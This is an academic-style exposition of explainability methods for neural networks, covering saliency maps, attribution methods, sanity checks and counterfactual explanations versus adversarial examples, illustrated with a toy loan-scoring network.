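If understanding is an ability, researchers can measure it by comparing how well people with and without an explanation predict what the network does next. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested saliency maps this way. These maps colour the parts of a picture by how much they supposedly mattered to the network.

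The researchers used a standard image network that detects 20 kinds of object, and left it less accurate than the best networks of the time so that it would make mistakes. The 64 participants, who all had a technical background, saw 14 new pictures and predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each. To help them, each new picture came with 12 similar ones and the network's results for those. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of the 12, missed it in three, and detected an animal that wasn't there in three. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, but never for the new picture. Independently of this, half saw the network's numerical scores. Everyone received £8, plus 50p for each correct prediction.

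Participants with saliency maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without them. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and meant less than one extra correct prediction per 14 pictures. The numerical scores made no significant difference, and neither the maps nor the scores made participants more confident.

Even 60.7% is lower than the 71% that someone would have scored by ignoring the explanations and always answering "yes". The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 pictures, correctly in six and wrongly in four. Someone could have picked up the strategy of always answering "yes" from the examples, since the network had reported the animal in nine out of every 12.

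Participants did worst on the pictures the network got wrong, where an explanation would have been most valuable. They were right about 79% of the pictures in which the network correctly found the animal, but only 47% of those in which it detected one that wasn't there and 37% of those in which it missed one. They expected the network to be correct about two-thirds of the time, but it was correct on only 43% of the pictures. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to compare types of error, and they included no pictures in which the network correctly found no animal.

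The maps did change what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 84% of the features listed by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% for people without maps. The rest were general properties like lighting or contrast. A map can't point to the brightness of a whole picture, so it may draw attention away from properties that matter. It also can't show what is missing. When the network failed to detect a horse, its map was usually almost blank. And a map that highlights a horse's legs doesn't show how much the score would fall without them, which people need to know to make a prediction.

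This study tested only one network and one way of making maps, so it can't show whether explanations are useful in general. Earlier experiments that Alqaraawi and colleagues describe gave mixed results. In one with 1,250 people, participants estimated a simple model's output better when they could see its weights and it had two inputs rather than eight. That model only multiplied and added, as the loan network mostly does, so participants could calculate the output themselves. In another, doctors who received a fuller explanation from a diagnostic system relied too much on the system and accepted its results even though they knew it could be wrong.

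Páez uses such experiments to argue for simplified models over explanations of single outputs. He cites the insulin study by van der Waa and colleagues, but the rules in that study did not help people predict new advice. Predicting new advice is closer to what he means by understanding than identifying the factor behind old advice. He also cites a 2009 study by Lim and colleagues, in which decision rules produced better understanding and more trust than what-if explanations. Together, the experiments support his criticism of explaining one case at a time better than they support his case for simplified models.

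Researchers could test explanations on people much more often than they do. Páez mentions a 2021 survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a user study. These explanations describe a changed input that would have led to a different output. In 2025, Dembinsky and colleagues still called human evaluation the gold standard for judging whether explanations help people, but they found that researchers seldom evaluated explanations systematically. They collected 362 publications on automatic measures, which are cheaper because they need no participants.

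Automatic measures also address whether saliency maps are accurate, which experiments with users can't establish. If people fail to predict a network's output from its saliency maps, the maps may be inaccurate, or they may be accurate but hard to use. Someone who sees a map that highlights the rails instead of the train can't tell whether the network relied on the rails or the map is wrong.

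## Do saliency maps report what the network did?

A saliency map can be a set of numbers instead of a picture. For the loan applicant, it is one score for her income and one for her debt. It is hard to say whether such a map is accurate, because the methods for making maps measure different things under the same name, "importance".

### Three ways to score the same refusal

The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly:

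gradient for input i = ∂s/∂xi

For our applicant, both hidden units are above zero. A little more income raises h1 by the same amount and doesn't change h2, so income gets 1. A little more debt lowers h1 and raises h2, and h2 counts double against her, so debt gets −1 − 2 = −3. Her map is (1, −3), with income first.

Gradients describe only small changes. Someone with an income of 3 and a debt of 4 has h1 = 0, and a slightly higher income would leave it at 0. Her income therefore gets a gradient of 0, although an income of 7 would get her the loan. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats such cases as a basic flaw. It compares the actual input with a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of whatever might deserve credit. If the two differ in only one feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature should not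 score zero.

Their own method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGi = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xi(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average gradient along the line. With a baseline of no income and no debt, the line runs from (0, 0) to (5, 4). Income stays above debt along the way, so its gradient is always 1 and it gets 5 × 1 = 5. Debt reaches 3 three quarters of the way along. Its gradient is −1 before that point and −3 after it, which averages −1.5, so debt gets 4 × −1.5 = −6. The two scores add up to −1, the difference between the applicant's −2 and the baseline's −1. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

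Shapley values come from economics, where they divide a shared cost among the people who caused it. The method switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over every possible order. With n inputs:

Shapley value of i = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of (output just after switching i − output just before)

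The loan network scores (0, 0) at −1, (5, 0) at 4, (0, 4) at −3 and (5, 4) at −2. If income switches first, it adds 5 and debt then subtracts 6. If debt switches first, it subtracts 2 and income then adds 1. The averages are 3 for income and −4 for debt, which again add up to −1. A 100-by-100-pixel picture has 10,000 inputs and too many orders to try, so software such as SHAP approximates the values.

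Integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree here because income and debt interact, with income affecting the output only once it exceeds debt. Sundararajan and colleagues give the simpler example of a function that outputs the lower of two numbers. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

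If the applicant had the same debt but no income, she would score −3, only one point less than she does now. The 5 that integrated gradients assigns to her income is therefore not the number of points her income adds to her score, given her debt.

### Compared with whom?

Now suppose the baseline is someone with an income of 7 and a debt of 2, who scores 4. The applicant earns 2 less, so integrated gradients attribute −2 × 1 = −2 to her income. Her debt is 2 higher and passes 3 halfway along the line, so its gradient averages −2 and its attribution is 2 × −2 = −4. The attribution to her income has switched from positive to negative, although she and the network are the same as before.

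Both results are correct. Her income helps her compared with someone who earns nothing and hurts her compared with someone who earns 7. Her neighbour and her sister, whose loans the bank approved, can also serve as baselines:

| Method | Baseline | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 1 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 5 | −6 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 3 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients | (7, 2) | −2 | −4 |
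| Integrated gradients | the neighbour, (7, 4) | −2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | the sister, (5, 2) | 0 | −4 |

Each baseline turns "Why this score?" into a different contrastive question, "Why this score rather than the baseline's?" A saliency map doesn't show which baseline was used, so a reader has to find that out some other way.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores account for the output itself. For image networks they suggest a black picture. In the loan network, an income of 1 with no debt and the neighbour's figures both score exactly 0, so this rule doesn't decide between them. The applicant's income gets 4 against the first baseline and −2 against the second. A black baseline also gives every black pixel a score of zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. If a network recognised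 crows by their black feathers, the feathers would be blank on the map.

SHAP usually avoids a single baseline by averaging over the training data, but then someone must decide how to fill in the inputs that are not yet switched on. One version fills them in based on how the inputs are related in the data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers showing that this version can give large scores to irrelevant inputs. If applicants born in March earned less than others, it could give our applicant's March birthday a negative score, even though birth month has a weight of zero. All the methods in the table correctly give birth month a score of zero.

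### One map for two networks

Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. Training can reach the same function with different weights, and they think such differences should not affect how much credit each input feature gets. Gradients and integrated gradients meet this requirement, and so do Shapley values, which depend only on outputs.

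So the other bank's network, with its three hidden units, has exactly the same maps as the original, and no map in the table can show whether a unit for high debt exists. Such maps can be grounded but, by design, cannot be faithful.

Lobet and Chiaromonte raise a more basic doubt. A network may never divide its output among its inputs at all, in which case any division is a rationalisation after the fact. The loan network fits this description, since it computes h1 and h2 but no separate contributions from income and debt. Lobet and Chiaromonte therefore build networks that must divide the output in order to produce it:

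y = a + π1(x)·z1 + π2(x)·z2 + …

Here the z's are features that people can interpret, such as pixels, and the π's are coefficients that the network computes for each input. The coefficients are the map, and the network uses them in its last step. On image classification, these maps were about as good as those of Grad-CAM, a popular gradient method, and the networks lost no accuracy. But ordinary hidden layers still compute the coefficients, so the map doesn't explain why a pixel got a high one.

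### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple test to address the worry that some maps had little to do with the network. They made maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers, and made the maps again. If a map stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it can't help anyone find out what the network learned.

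"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested the image classifier Inception v3 and smaller networks that recognise digits or items of clothing. One version of the test randomised the layers cumulatively, starting at the output, and another randomised one layer at a time. The gradient maps changed, and so did those of Grad-CAM, which shows coarse regions based on the last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, however much of the network was random.

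Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the hidden units. This tends to produce sharp, attractive pictures. In the loan network, it discards the weight of −2 that connects h2 to the score, so the applicant's map is (1, −1) instead of (1, −3). The map would be the same if that weight were −50.

After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but its positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. The old and new maps looked related when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but the correlation fell to about zero when they kept them. The outline remains because the method multiplies the gradients by the picture, and random numbers multiplied by a picture of a bird still look somewhat like a bird.

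In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the correct answers in the training data and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled answers. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using a network. Outlines often coincide with the object, so viewers readily take them for an explanation.

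The gradient results have held up fairly well. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method tested on images responded to randomisation unless the method modified the gradients during backpropagation. The dispute is about what it proves when a method fails the test.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a correct map for a random network may too. They therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a certain group of classes, here the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs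 for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, and it did as well as the plain gradient. So guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, at least on some tasks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also found that randomising a network from the output downwards leaves the early layers intact for a while, so any input these layers ignore stays irrelevant to the output. In the loan network, we could replace the weights on h1 and h2 with any numbers, and birth month would still make no difference. A correct map must still give birth month a score of zero, so it must partly resemble the old map. Binder and colleagues also proved that a method that outputs random noise gets an excellent result on the test, because its new maps never resemble its old ones. When they blurred the regions that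 each method scored highest, guided backpropagation did much better than gradients at finding the regions that mattered to the output.

The verdict even depends on the measure of similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares maps for 28 cases before and after complete randomisation. The maps from RISE, which covers random parts of a picture and measures the output, had a cosine similarity of 0.999, which suggests that nothing had changed. But smooth maps have a high cosine similarity whatever they highlight. The correlation between the two rankings of regions was −0.076, and the top-scoring tenth of regions overlapped about as much as it would by chance.

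The scrambling test is therefore a poor way to rank methods. Passing it means very little, since noise also passes. But when a method fails, that is a good reason to look for the cause, which for guided backpropagation is easy to find in its formula.

### What nobody can infer from a map

Bilodeau and colleagues asked what a person can learn about a network's behaviour from a saliency map alone. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a network adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function.

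Suppose two banks score applicants by income alone. Both give 0 points for no income and 1 point for an income of 5. At the first bank, the score rises steadily with income. At the second, it rises to 2 points at an income of 4 and then falls by a point for each further unit. For an applicant who earns 5, completeness requires the method to attribute 1 point to income at both banks, because her score is 1 point above the baseline of no income and income is the only input. A small raise would increase her score at the first bank and lower it at the second, but she cannot tell from the map which would happen. Linearity extends the same construction to networks with many inputs.

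To state the result in general, imagine that someone uses a map to decide between two hypotheses about how the network responds to small changes in one input, such as "it rises with income" and "it falls with income". Let sensitivity be the probability that she recognises a falling network, and specificity the probability that she recognises a rising one, each for the least favourable network she can't rule out. Then, whatever rule she uses to read the map:

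sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to beat a coin.

The proof requires that the input can vary over some interval around its actual value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes she is asking about. It also requires that the network could be any of a rich set of functions, including ones that behave as she imagines near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Networks built from units like max(0, z) can easily produce such functions.

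The theorem depends heavily on the second assumption. If the applicant knows that the bank's score never falls as income rises, she can rule out the awkward cases, but then she didn't need the map to find the direction. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, since most methods recover them exactly. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient if the question is about small enough changes, because the gradient doesn't depend on a distant baseline. In the loan example, raising the applicant's income would raise her score. The gradient of 1 has the correct sign for that question, while the −2 from the (7, 2) baseline does not.

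A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and wine, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and tried to infer from the maps whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. They checked these inferences by changing the input by up to 10% of its range, in 20 steps, and running the network each time. Inferences from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all cases. Gradients and two related local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was near chance.

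The image results are weaker evidence against saliency maps than they seem, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate input, and hardly anyone who looks at a map wants to know what happens if one pixel gets slightly brighter. The results for tabular data are harder to dismiss, because people do use scores there to judge what changing a single input would do. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the treatment's estimated benefit. In the table above, the applicant's debt gets a score of zero when she is compared with her neighbour, yet paying off one unit of it would get her the loan.

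To fix this, they propose running the network on changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether ten pixels, such as those of a watermark on an X-ray, change the output by 1%. The test would detect over 90% of the networks that respond to the watermark and never flag one that doesn't, provided that the output cannot change too steeply. Networks with many inputs need far more runs, while a handful is enough for the loan network.

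*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry much the same information, as salary and tax paid do. Equally good networks may rely mostly on one or mostly on the other, so a ranking that is faithful to each network must change when the bank retrains. This matters much less to an applicant refused by one particular network than to someone who wants to know which feature is important in general.

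### Checking a map without an answer key

Schuster and Boge describe the central difficulty as a lack of ground truth. Judging whether a saliency map is correct requires knowing which parts of the input mattered to the network's output, and people usually don't know this.

Researchers have tried several indirect tests of saliency maps. Some delete the pixels with the highest scores and see how far the output falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output could fall for that reason alone. Other researchers check whether the map covers an object that people have outlined by hand. But a network may recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, and then a map that leaves out the leaf is wrong about the network. Lobet and Chiaromonte describe a case in which a map highlights half of a cat while the network relied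 on the other half. A map can therefore fit the outline without showing what the network used.

Tasks like the espresso and the baboon come closer, because a network can do well on them only by using the right object. But these tasks are artificial, and a method that succeeds on them may fail on a medical scan.

Schuster and Boge propose two criteria for cases in which no ground truth is available. Explanatory robustness compares methods: methods with the same goal should give the same explanation for the same output, and different explanations for different ones. Explanation method robustness applies to a single method. If z is an input with its output and X(z) is the explanation the method gives for it, then for suitable tolerances:

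if z1 and z2 are less than ε apart, X(z1) and X(z2) are less than δ apart

if z1 and z2 are more than ε′ apart, X(z1) and X(z2) are more than δ′ apart

They let the second condition have exceptions, since two quite different cases sometimes deserve the same explanation.

Popular methods often fail these tests. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which SHAP and the similar tool LIME rarely agreed, and another in which adding a constant to every input changed several kinds of map but not the network's prediction. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the scrambling experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, so Schuster and Boge overstate the result when they count those experiments as a failure for most saliency maps.

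Schuster and Boge want each method to meet their criteria on its own before anyone compares methods, because several methods can agree for bad reasons. For example, the gradient for the woman with an income of 3 and a debt of 4 is (0, −2), and integrated gradients from (0, 0) also give (0, −2). Applicants with nearly the same figures get nearly the same maps from both methods, and our original applicant gets clearly different ones, so in these cases the two methods satisfy both criteria. Yet the woman's income did have something to do with her refusal, because an income of 7 would have got her the loan. The methods agree because both use gradients only from points where h1 is 0. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, and offer their criteria only as necessary conditions.

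They may be too strict even for that. With a debt of 4, incomes of 3.9 and 4.1 lead to almost the same score, but the gradient for income jumps from 0 to 1 because h1 switches on at 4. A method that smoothed away this jump would be more robust but would describe the network less accurately. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a related proof by Hidde Fokkema and others that methods whose scores vary smoothly can produce bad recommendations near a network's decision boundary, where the best change may switch abruptly.

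Schuster and Boge seem too pessimistic in calling consistency the only generally available way to make explanations more trustworthy. Nobody can look up how much a pixel "mattered", because the word has no agreed meaning here. But anyone with access to the network can make a specific change and see what the output becomes.

### Turning a map into a claim

By Hempel's standard, a saliency map is not an explanation. It contains no law and no deduction, and since it is a set of numbers or colours, it isn't true or false until someone says what it means. Boge and Mosig note that several philosophers, including Páez and Buijsman, have made a similar complaint about the outputs of explainable AI in general.

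Completeness lets us deduce the applicant's score from the attributions. The baseline scores −1, income adds 5 and debt takes away 6, so she scores −2. This deduction is valid, but it isn't a deductive-nomological explanation because none of its premises is a law. Nobody could have used the 5 and the 6 to predict her score either, because they come from dividing up the difference between her score and the baseline's, so her score had to be known first.

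The gradient comes closer to what Hempel wanted. Its values, 1 and −3, are the coefficients of x1 and x2 in the shorter formula for people like our applicant, s = x1 − 3·x2 + 5. With the formula and the range of cases it covers, we can deduce her score and the income she needs. The map alone doesn't give her the constant or the range, so she cannot tell how far to trust it.

A map can therefore be grounded if its maker states the method and the baseline, but it becomes informative only once someone interprets it. Boge and Mosig accept this but argue that it is no reason to abandon maps, since scientists always need background knowledge to interpret a representation. They argue that scientists should turn the map into a hypothesis and test it, ideally with an experiment for which rival hypotheses predict a different result.

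The applicant might divide the −6 for debt by her four units and infer that each unit lowers her score by 1.5 points. Paying off one unit would then leave her at −0.5, and the bank would still refuse her. But when the bank enters a debt of 3, the network returns 1, so her hypothesis is false. The gradient correctly predicts 1, though it would predict the wrong score if she paid off a second unit.

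One of Boge and Mosig's cases comes from cancer research. Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to classify images of tissue as tumorous or not, and produced maps of the regions that mattered most to its classifications. The obvious hypothesis was that these regions contained tumour, and a rival was that the network had just picked out bright pixels. People can't readily interpret images of this kind, so the researchers stained the tissue itself with the dyes that pathologists use to identify tumours. The stained regions were consistent with the maps.

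Boge and Mosig say that this result helps people understand the network rather than the disease, because doctors already knew what tumours look like under the stain. Even as a test of the network, the result is incomplete, because the stain shows that the highlighted regions contain tumour but not that the network relied on it. If the tumours in these samples were also the brightest regions, we would expect the same match whether the network relied on tumour or on brightness. A more direct test would replace the highlighted regions with images of healthy tissue of the same brightness and run the network again. If it still classified the sample as tumorous, that would be evidence that it had not relied on the tumour, however well the map matched the stain.

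## What separates a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial example?

A bank that can run its network on changed inputs doesn't need a map to tell an applicant what would have got her the loan. It can look for a changed application that the network approves and describe the difference. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) called this a counterfactual explanation and proposed, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, giving one for every automated decision. In their example, a bank refuses someone a loan on an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. The EU's Court of Justice thought a court might accept a similar answer in CK's case.

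An adversarial example is also an altered input, changed slightly and often imperceptibly so that a network gets it wrong. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, mentions a 3D-printed turtle that image software labels a rifle. The search for such an input can be identical to the search for a counterfactual explanation. But the applicant learns something from "an income of 7 would have been enough", while someone who looks at a subtly altered picture usually learns nothing about why the label changed.

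### Searching for the nearest approval

The search starts from the actual input x and a desired output y′. It looks for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the network and d measures the distance between inputs. The first term grows as the network's output moves away from the desired one, and the second grows as the changed input moves away from the actual one. The number λ sets how much the first term counts. Software that trains a network by adjusting its weights can also run this search, by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input.

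For our applicant, x is (5, 4), with income first, and the desired score is 0, the lowest that the bank approves. Suppose d is the square of the straight-line distance. With λ = 1, the search gives an income of about 5.18 and a debt of about 3.45. The score is then −0.18, which is still a refusal, because the search balances closeness to the desired score against the size of the change. With λ = 10, the score is −0.02. Wachter and colleagues therefore keep raising λ until the output is close enough to the target. Here, the search approaches (5.2, 3.4), which scores 5.2 − 3 × 3.4 + 5 = 0.

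### Three correct answers

The bank could also have told the applicant to raise her income to 7 or to cut her debt to 3⅓:

| Changed input | What changes | Straight-line distance | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 4) | income up by 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (5, 3⅓) | debt down by ⅔ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| (5.2, 3.4) | income up by 0.2, debt down by 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.8 |

All three inputs score exactly 0, so all three answers are grounded. They don't contradict each other, because each describes a different change. But one would require her to find a better-paid job, another to pay off part of her debt, and the last to do a little of both.

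Which answer is nearest depends on the measure. Straight-line distance favours the mixed answer, because squaring makes two small changes cheaper than one larger change. Simply adding up the changes favours cutting the debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding them up after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is how far a typical person's value lies from the median:

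d(x, x′) = |x1 − x1′| / MAD1 + |x2 − x2′| / MAD2

Answers chosen by this measure tend to change only a few features, which makes them easier to communicate. If the MAD is 2 for income and 0.5 for debt, the distance is 2/2 = 1 for raising her income and 0.67/0.5 = 1.33 for cutting her debt, so the nearest answer is now an income of 7. Each of the three answers is therefore the nearest by some reasonable measure.

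Choosing a distance measure also means assuming how hard each feature is to change. Dividing by the MAD treats a feature as easy to change if it varies a lot between people. Income varies a lot, for example, but few people can raise theirs at will. The idea of a nearest alternative comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who judged what-if statements by the possible world most similar to the actual one. Freiesleben notes that Lewis considered the vagueness of "similar" the weak point of his theory.

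Wachter and colleagues showed how much the distance measure matters, using a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, straight-line distance produced a counterfactual with a grade average of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum. Grades cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so a huge change in grades counted as a small distance. The weighted sum produced a counterfactual with the same grades and an exam score of 34.9.

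One response is to give people several answers, which Wachter and colleagues often prefer to giving only the nearest one. But as Freiesleben says, someone still has to decide how many to give and which ones. In the loan example, the bank could give the rule about minimum incomes instead, but nobody can write such a short rule for most large networks.

Nearness still matters because it keeps irrelevant changes out of the explanation. The bank would also approve someone with an income of 7 who was born in July, but if it mentioned July, the applicant would think her March birthday had counted against her. The nearest answer never includes a new birth month, because changing the month adds distance without improving the score. Freiesleben makes the same point about an answer that needlessly changes the applicant's gender. A counterfactual search can therefore exclude the irrelevant premise about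 March that Hempel's conditions allowed.

However, a feature the answer leaves out may still matter. "Cut your debt to 3⅓" doesn't mention income, although income affects the score. In the law school example, the weighted search changed both the race and the exam scores of the two black students, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. It left the race of the three white students unchanged, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race was irrelevant to the predictions for them.

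### The same search on a picture

DeepFool is a standard attack on image classifiers. It uses the gradient ∇s and takes the step

−(s / ‖∇s‖²)·∇s

The applicant's gradient of (1, −3) has a squared length of 1 + 9 = 10. Her score is −2, so DeepFool would change her figures by 0.2 × (1, −3) = (0.2, −0.6). The new figures are (5.2, 3.4), the same answer as before.

In a photograph, such a step may alter thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see and so change the network's label. The label would indeed have been different if the pixels had had those values. That statement is as grounded as the advice to the applicant, but it isn't informative to a viewer.

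Wachter and colleagues called DeepFool's altered image "a counterfactual by a different name", but they suggested two reasons why such images don't explain anything. Attackers usually measure distance in ways that spread the change over many pixels, and the altered images lie slightly outside the range of real images, so they don't describe a possible world.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. Other researchers had made a network mislabel most of the images they tried by changing a single pixel in each. Such a change is as sparse as possible and easy to see, but it explains nothing. People have also printed adversarial images, photographed them with poor cameras and fooled networks with the photographs, so these images can exist in the real world. Browne and Swift conclude that the two kinds of search are mathematically equivalent but differ in what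 the changed numbers mean. People understand what an income is and why a bank might care about it, whereas the redness of one pixel means nothing to them.

Experiments with meaningful features support the claim that the two are equivalent. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021), Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues proved that for a linear model, Wachter's method and two well-known attacks, including DeepFool, give identical answers under certain settings. They then compared the methods on neural networks that predicted people's incomes or decided whether to release defendants on bail. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them. The correlation between the rankings from Wachter's method and those from the attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same order. An attack on a table of personal data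 therefore produces much the same advice as an explanation method.

Freiesleben nevertheless thinks that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different things. In his definitions, c is a counterfactual for x if

d(c, x) is as small as possible, given that f(c) ≠ f(x)

and a is an adversarial example for x if

d(a, x) < ε, f(a) ≠ f(x), and f(a) is not the correct label for a

A counterfactual is the nearest input to the original that gets a different output, whether or not that output is correct. An adversarial example only has to be near enough for the attacker's purposes, but the network must get it wrong. Freiesleben imagines a classifier that labels every image correctly. A picture of a 3 would still have a counterfactual, the nearest picture with a different label, perhaps a 9 that looks rather like a 3. But nobody could construct an adversarial example, because the classifier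 never makes mistakes.

His account also explains why searches on images so often find mistakes. There are vastly more possible images than training images, and the training images in different classes are usually far apart. The nearest image with a different label is therefore likely to be unlike any training image, and the network is unreliable on such images. Tables of personal data have fewer features with simpler relationships between them, so a small change more often produces a case on which the network is reliable.

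### Which requirement matters for explanation

Freiesleben's definitions separate the two concepts, but whether the network's output is correct doesn't decide whether a counterfactual explains anything. In one of his examples, a bank's form asks about pets, and an applicant gets a loan by claiming to have two more than she has. If pets have nothing to do with repayment, her form is an adversarial example. "With two more pets, you would have got the loan" would still be an excellent explanation of the original refusal, because she would learn that the network relies on something irrelevant and could contest the decision.

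It is also hard to check whether a loan decision is correct. Browne and Swift point out that there is no independent truth to compare such decisions with. The bank could only find out whether our applicant would repay with an income of 7 by lending to her.

Realism matters more for advice than for explanation. The student can't act on a grade average of 8.4, but an engineer might learn a lot from finding out that a network would have approved a 200-year-old. The printed adversarial images show that a realistic counterfactual can still be uninformative.

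Browne and Swift seem right that the remaining candidate, meaning, is the main difference between a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example. But they look for it in the individual features, and a change can be meaningful even if no single feature is. Freiesleben shows counterfactuals for handwritten digits in which a line at the lower left distinguishes a 6 from a 5. We can see that the network is sensitive to the line without knowing what any one pixel means. He also shows an adversarial example in which scattered dots around a 0 cause the network to classify it as a 5. A postal service that sorts letters with this network could learn from both pictures, because its staff can see and describe both changes.

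Correctness and realism can help make a change meaningful. People decide which labels are correct for images, so if a network correctly relabels an altered picture, people must be able to recognise the alteration. Similarly, a search limited to realistic digits tends to move whole strokes instead of adding faint noise. But the pets example shows that a change can be meaningful without a correct label.

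Browne and Swift proposed another way to find meaningful changes, by changing hidden units instead of pixels. In their invented example, a network labels a picture "building" because a hidden unit for hubcaps has a value of 0.32, and it would have chosen "car" if the value had been 0.87. They thought in 2020 that researchers had not reliably found such units, and some of the units researchers had studied responded to both cats and cars. The later swap of Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku has the form they proposed.

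*Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead changes the network, by adding a term to the training objective that rewards plausible counterfactuals that people can act on. It also tests whether this makes the network harder to attack. There is good reason to expect that it does, because if the nearest change that alters the output is large and recognisable, no imperceptible change can alter it.

### Unstable advice

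Even with meaningful features, the counterfactual a search finds may depend on where it starts. For an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 2, both hidden units are at zero and stay there under small changes. An income of 3 would get her the loan, but a search that follows the gradient can't discover this because the gradient is zero. If the search starts from an income of 2.5, it finds that more income helps. Wachter and colleagues start from several random inputs and keep the best result.

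*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that slightly different inputs can lead searches for counterfactual explanations to very different answers. A dishonest developer could exploit this so that the advice seems equally hard to follow for two groups but is much easier for one, about twice as easy on credit data and up to 20 times as easy on crime data. Slack and colleagues suggest countering this by adding random noise to the starting point, letting the search change fewer features, or using a smaller network. Noise reduced the 20-fold difference to 1.2, but the network's accuracy fell from 81% to 75%.

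Even an honest bank's advice can stop working when the bank retrains its network. All three answers for our applicant score exactly 0. If retraining changes the constant in the score from −1 to −1.1, all three fail, and the bank again refuses someone who has spent a year raising her income to 7. Freiesleben adds that the advice can fail over time even if the network stays the same. By the time an applicant earns enough, she may be five years older, and the bank may refuse her because of her age.

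Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often counterfactuals stop working when the network changes. They trained five small networks on each of four datasets, generated counterfactuals for cases with an unfavourable output, and tested them on 200 changed versions of each network. Some versions had different training data or a different random starting point, and others had slightly altered weights. On average, only 52.1% of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method still worked on home equity credit data. The method's best result was 67.8%, on breast cancer data. The networks had not changed much. Retraining on resampled data, for example, altered about 5% of their predictions. But the nearest counterfactual lies at the boundary between the two outputs, where even a small shift can reverse the result.

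More robust methods look for counterfactuals farther from the decision boundary. RobX moves each counterfactual towards a training example that the network puts in the desired class with some margin. At least 99.9% of its counterfactuals survived on every dataset, but on the credit data their average change per feature was more than twice that of Wachter's method. BetaRCE, from 2025, tests each candidate on a set of retrained networks, and between 97% and 99.3% of its counterfactuals survived.

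A robustness guarantee covers only the kinds of model change it assumes. A method called APΔS guarantees, with high probability, that its counterfactuals survive small random changes to the network's weights. On the breast cancer data, 94% did so, but only 11% survived when Kostrzewa and Zięba retrained the network from a different random start. The method did much better on the credit data, where 94.7% of its counterfactuals survived on average, although they required smaller changes to the input than those from Wachter's method. Robust counterfactuals therefore don't always require larger input changes, though they usually did in this comparison.

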